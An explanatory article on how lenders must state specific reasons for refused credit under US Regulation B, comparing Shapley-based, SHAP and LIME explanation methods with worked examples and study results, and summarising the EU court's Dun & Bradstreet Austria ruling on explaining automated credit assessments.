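A lender's duty to explain a refused loan comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements the Act. The regulation requires specific reasons, according to the text quoted by a user of the banking forum BankersOnline in *reg b adverse action*. A lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

*Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must name every one that was a principal reason. It must give the true reason even when the connection to credit seems unclear, as with the age of a car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against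 the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

These rules exclude some explanations that would be defensible in other settings. For instance, a notice based on conditional Shapley values could name a correlated factor that the model never scored.

The CFPB does not prescribe one method for selecting reasons, but it gives two examples. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average and names the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One example uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Both assume that each factor has its own score, as in an additive scorecard. In most neural networks and boosted trees, a feature's effect depends on the other features, so the feature has no separate score to compare.

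The CFPB issued a circular reminding lenders to "validate the accuracy" of methods that approximate a complex model, but did not tell them how (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). According to Shanklin and colleagues, the CFPB withdrew this circular and a later one in 2025, as part of a broader withdrawal of guidance. A final rule in 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", which had covered neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. The rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The Act and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons.

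### Dividing the gap between two applicants

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a procedure for finding the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of overdue accounts.
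2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Subtract the reference profile's log-odds of default from the applicant's.
4. Divide the difference among the groups by Shapley values, switching groups from the reference's values to the applicant's in every possible order.
5. Report the groups with the largest shares.

Grouping avoids unrealistic mixtures of correlated features, for which the model is unreliable.

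The lender's model, max(x1, x2) + 0.5 · x3, shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose the lender requires a score of 1.2 and refuses a loan to an applicant at (0.7, 0.6, 0.6), who scores 1.0. The two income records form one group and repayment history forms the other. A higher score is better in this model, so the shares divide the applicant's shortfall.

| Reference profile | Its score | Share of income | Share of repayment history |
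|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect applicant (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Barely approved, with a good repayment history (0.75, 0.7, 0.9) | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Nearest point on the approval line (0.86, 0.6, 0.68) | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The main reason is income in the first and third rows and repayment history in the second. Nair and colleagues discuss references like the first and third, and their method accepts any approved profile as the reference. The shares add up exactly in every row, but as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, this doesn't show that the reference is appropriate.

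Grouping can also change the main reason for a refusal. Without grouping, the comparison with the perfect applicant gives 0.15 to each income record and 0.20 to repayment history, so repayment history becomes the main reason.

Nair and colleagues illustrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers with ten features. They trained a neural network in which, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk, and refused anyone whose probability of default exceeded 25%. Their reference profile used the 75th percentile of each feature and had a default probability of 1.6%. For an applicant with a probability of 29.4%, the procedure attributed 59% of the difference from the reference profile to the age of the credit history and 36% to recent credit inquiries. For another at 85.8%, it attributed 76% to overdue accounts and 30% to credit age. These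 shares total more than 100% because the applicant's balances lowered the predicted risk.

In log-odds, the first applicant was 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the limit for approval. The procedure therefore divided a gap about 15 times as large as the one that led to the refusal.

The results also show that a lender can't calculate the share of a group of features by adding up their separate shares. For the second applicant, the two balance features had separate shares that add up to −0.17, but their share as a group was −0.33. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the same warning about adding up TreeSHAP values. It also notes that grouping has a drawback, because a large share for revolving credit doesn't show whether the notice should name high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

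### Which choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the purposes of the notice justify the choices in this procedure. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to be able to correct errors.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval line because a notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them. Comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified does this better than comparing them with someone outstanding. They also cite the CFPB's first example, which uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but this support is limited because the second example uses all applicants. Another difficulty is that two of the references for the lender's model lie exactly on the approval line but give opposite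 main reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues consider the treatment of interactions an open question. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Overdue payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
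| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name overdue payments and inquiries. If the applicant were 3.5 above the limit, correcting the credit history or the utilization would be enough for approval, but correcting either of the named factors would not. If the utilization figure in the applicant's credit file were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

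The lender's refused applicant is in a similar position when the income records are separate. Each record has a smaller share than repayment history, yet raising either one to 1 adds 0.3 to the score, more than a perfect repayment history would add. Grouping the two records solves this because both measure income. Grouping is less natural for credit history and utilization, which are different reasons for refusal.

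Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets zero. The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to rank factors that act jointly. A lender that uses Shapley values assumes that "principal" means having the largest share.

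### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

In a study for the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, Blattner and colleagues tested how well existing tools identify the reasons for refusals. Using credit-bureau data on more than 600,000 credit card applications, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 features, and XGBoost and a larger neural network on 652. Five companies' tools and four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME then each selected four features for 3,000 applicants. XGBoost had given all of these applicants a probability of default above 10%, the limit for approval.

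In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model would approve that "neighbour". If the four features account for the refusal, the model should approve few neighbours. In the second test, they improved the values of those features and measured the change in the predicted probability of default.

| Tools | Neighbours approved: large models | Neighbours approved: logistic regression | Change in default risk: large models | Change in default risk: logistic regression |
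|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| Random features | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 point |

On the large models, LIME did only slightly better than random features in the first test. In the second test, its features moved the risk in the wrong direction on average. But on the logistic regression, its features lowered the risk more than SHAP's did. Blattner and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME relies on a linear approximation.

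How a tool sorted its scores also mattered. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by absolute value, which can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. On the large models, between 15% and 24% of their neighbours were approved. Two of the three LIME tools also used absolute values, so part of LIME's poor result may come from the sorting. Sorting can't account for all of it, because even the best LIME tool had 20% of neighbours approved, compared with 6% for the worst of the four SHAP tools in the table.

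The neighbour test can't by itself show that a notice names factors the model scored. If a model uses one of two features that always agree, naming the other gives the same neighbours. The second test partly guards against this. For the four SHAP tools in the table, improving the named features always lowered the risk more than improving the features most closely correlated with them. Blattner and colleagues caution that nobody knew the correct reasons, so the tests can only compare tools with each other and with simple benchmarks.

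Even these four SHAP tools often chose different features. On the large models, two of them agreed on an average of 1.8 of four features, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping related features removes most of the disagreement, but their figures only partly support this. With 14 categories, such as loan balance and credit limit, agreement on the large models rose to just 2.25. It reached 3.1 with four categories, such as mortgage and credit card, but with so few categories, two lists are likely to match anyway.

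The reasons also changed with the model. For the same applicant, the lists that the SHAP tools produced for XGBoost and for the larger neural network shared only 30% of their features. Each list could still be faithful to its own model.

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to suggest changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. The table gives averages over four or five tools per model.

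| Model | Features changed per applicant | Applicants then approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% |

One tool got 98% of applicants approved by XGBoost, but it changed an average of 235 features. Many of the proposed changes were also larger than any the researchers had observed over a year. Some applicants were probably too far above the limit for any realistic change to help.

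The features in these plans often differed from those the same company had named as reasons. For 25% to 37% of applicants, depending on the model, the two lists had no features in common. The mismatch that Shanklin and colleagues describe with invented numbers therefore also occurs with real credit records.

The study did not cover the last step in writing a notice, when a lender turns feature names into phrases consumers can understand. The data provider required the researchers to hide some of the names. Lenders can also make a notice less accurate at this step by compressing hundreds of features into four short phrases.

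### What a European applicant must be told

European law gives applicants a right to a fuller explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile operator. The credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated process to rate her as not creditworthy, but the information it later sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

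The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the calculation. An expert for the Austrian court had recommended giving her the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula alone or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

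The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual. The lender could tell its refused applicant that a value of 0.9 on either income record, or of 1 on repayment history, would have led to approval. Unlike the Shapley shares, these statements need no reference profile. But a single counterfactual might not satisfy the American rule, because it could leave out a principal reason. An American notice could list just "income" and "repayment history", without any values.

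Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it was protecting a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with this requirement. If the Austrian court confirms that the actual assessment differed from the favourable score, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at that assessment.
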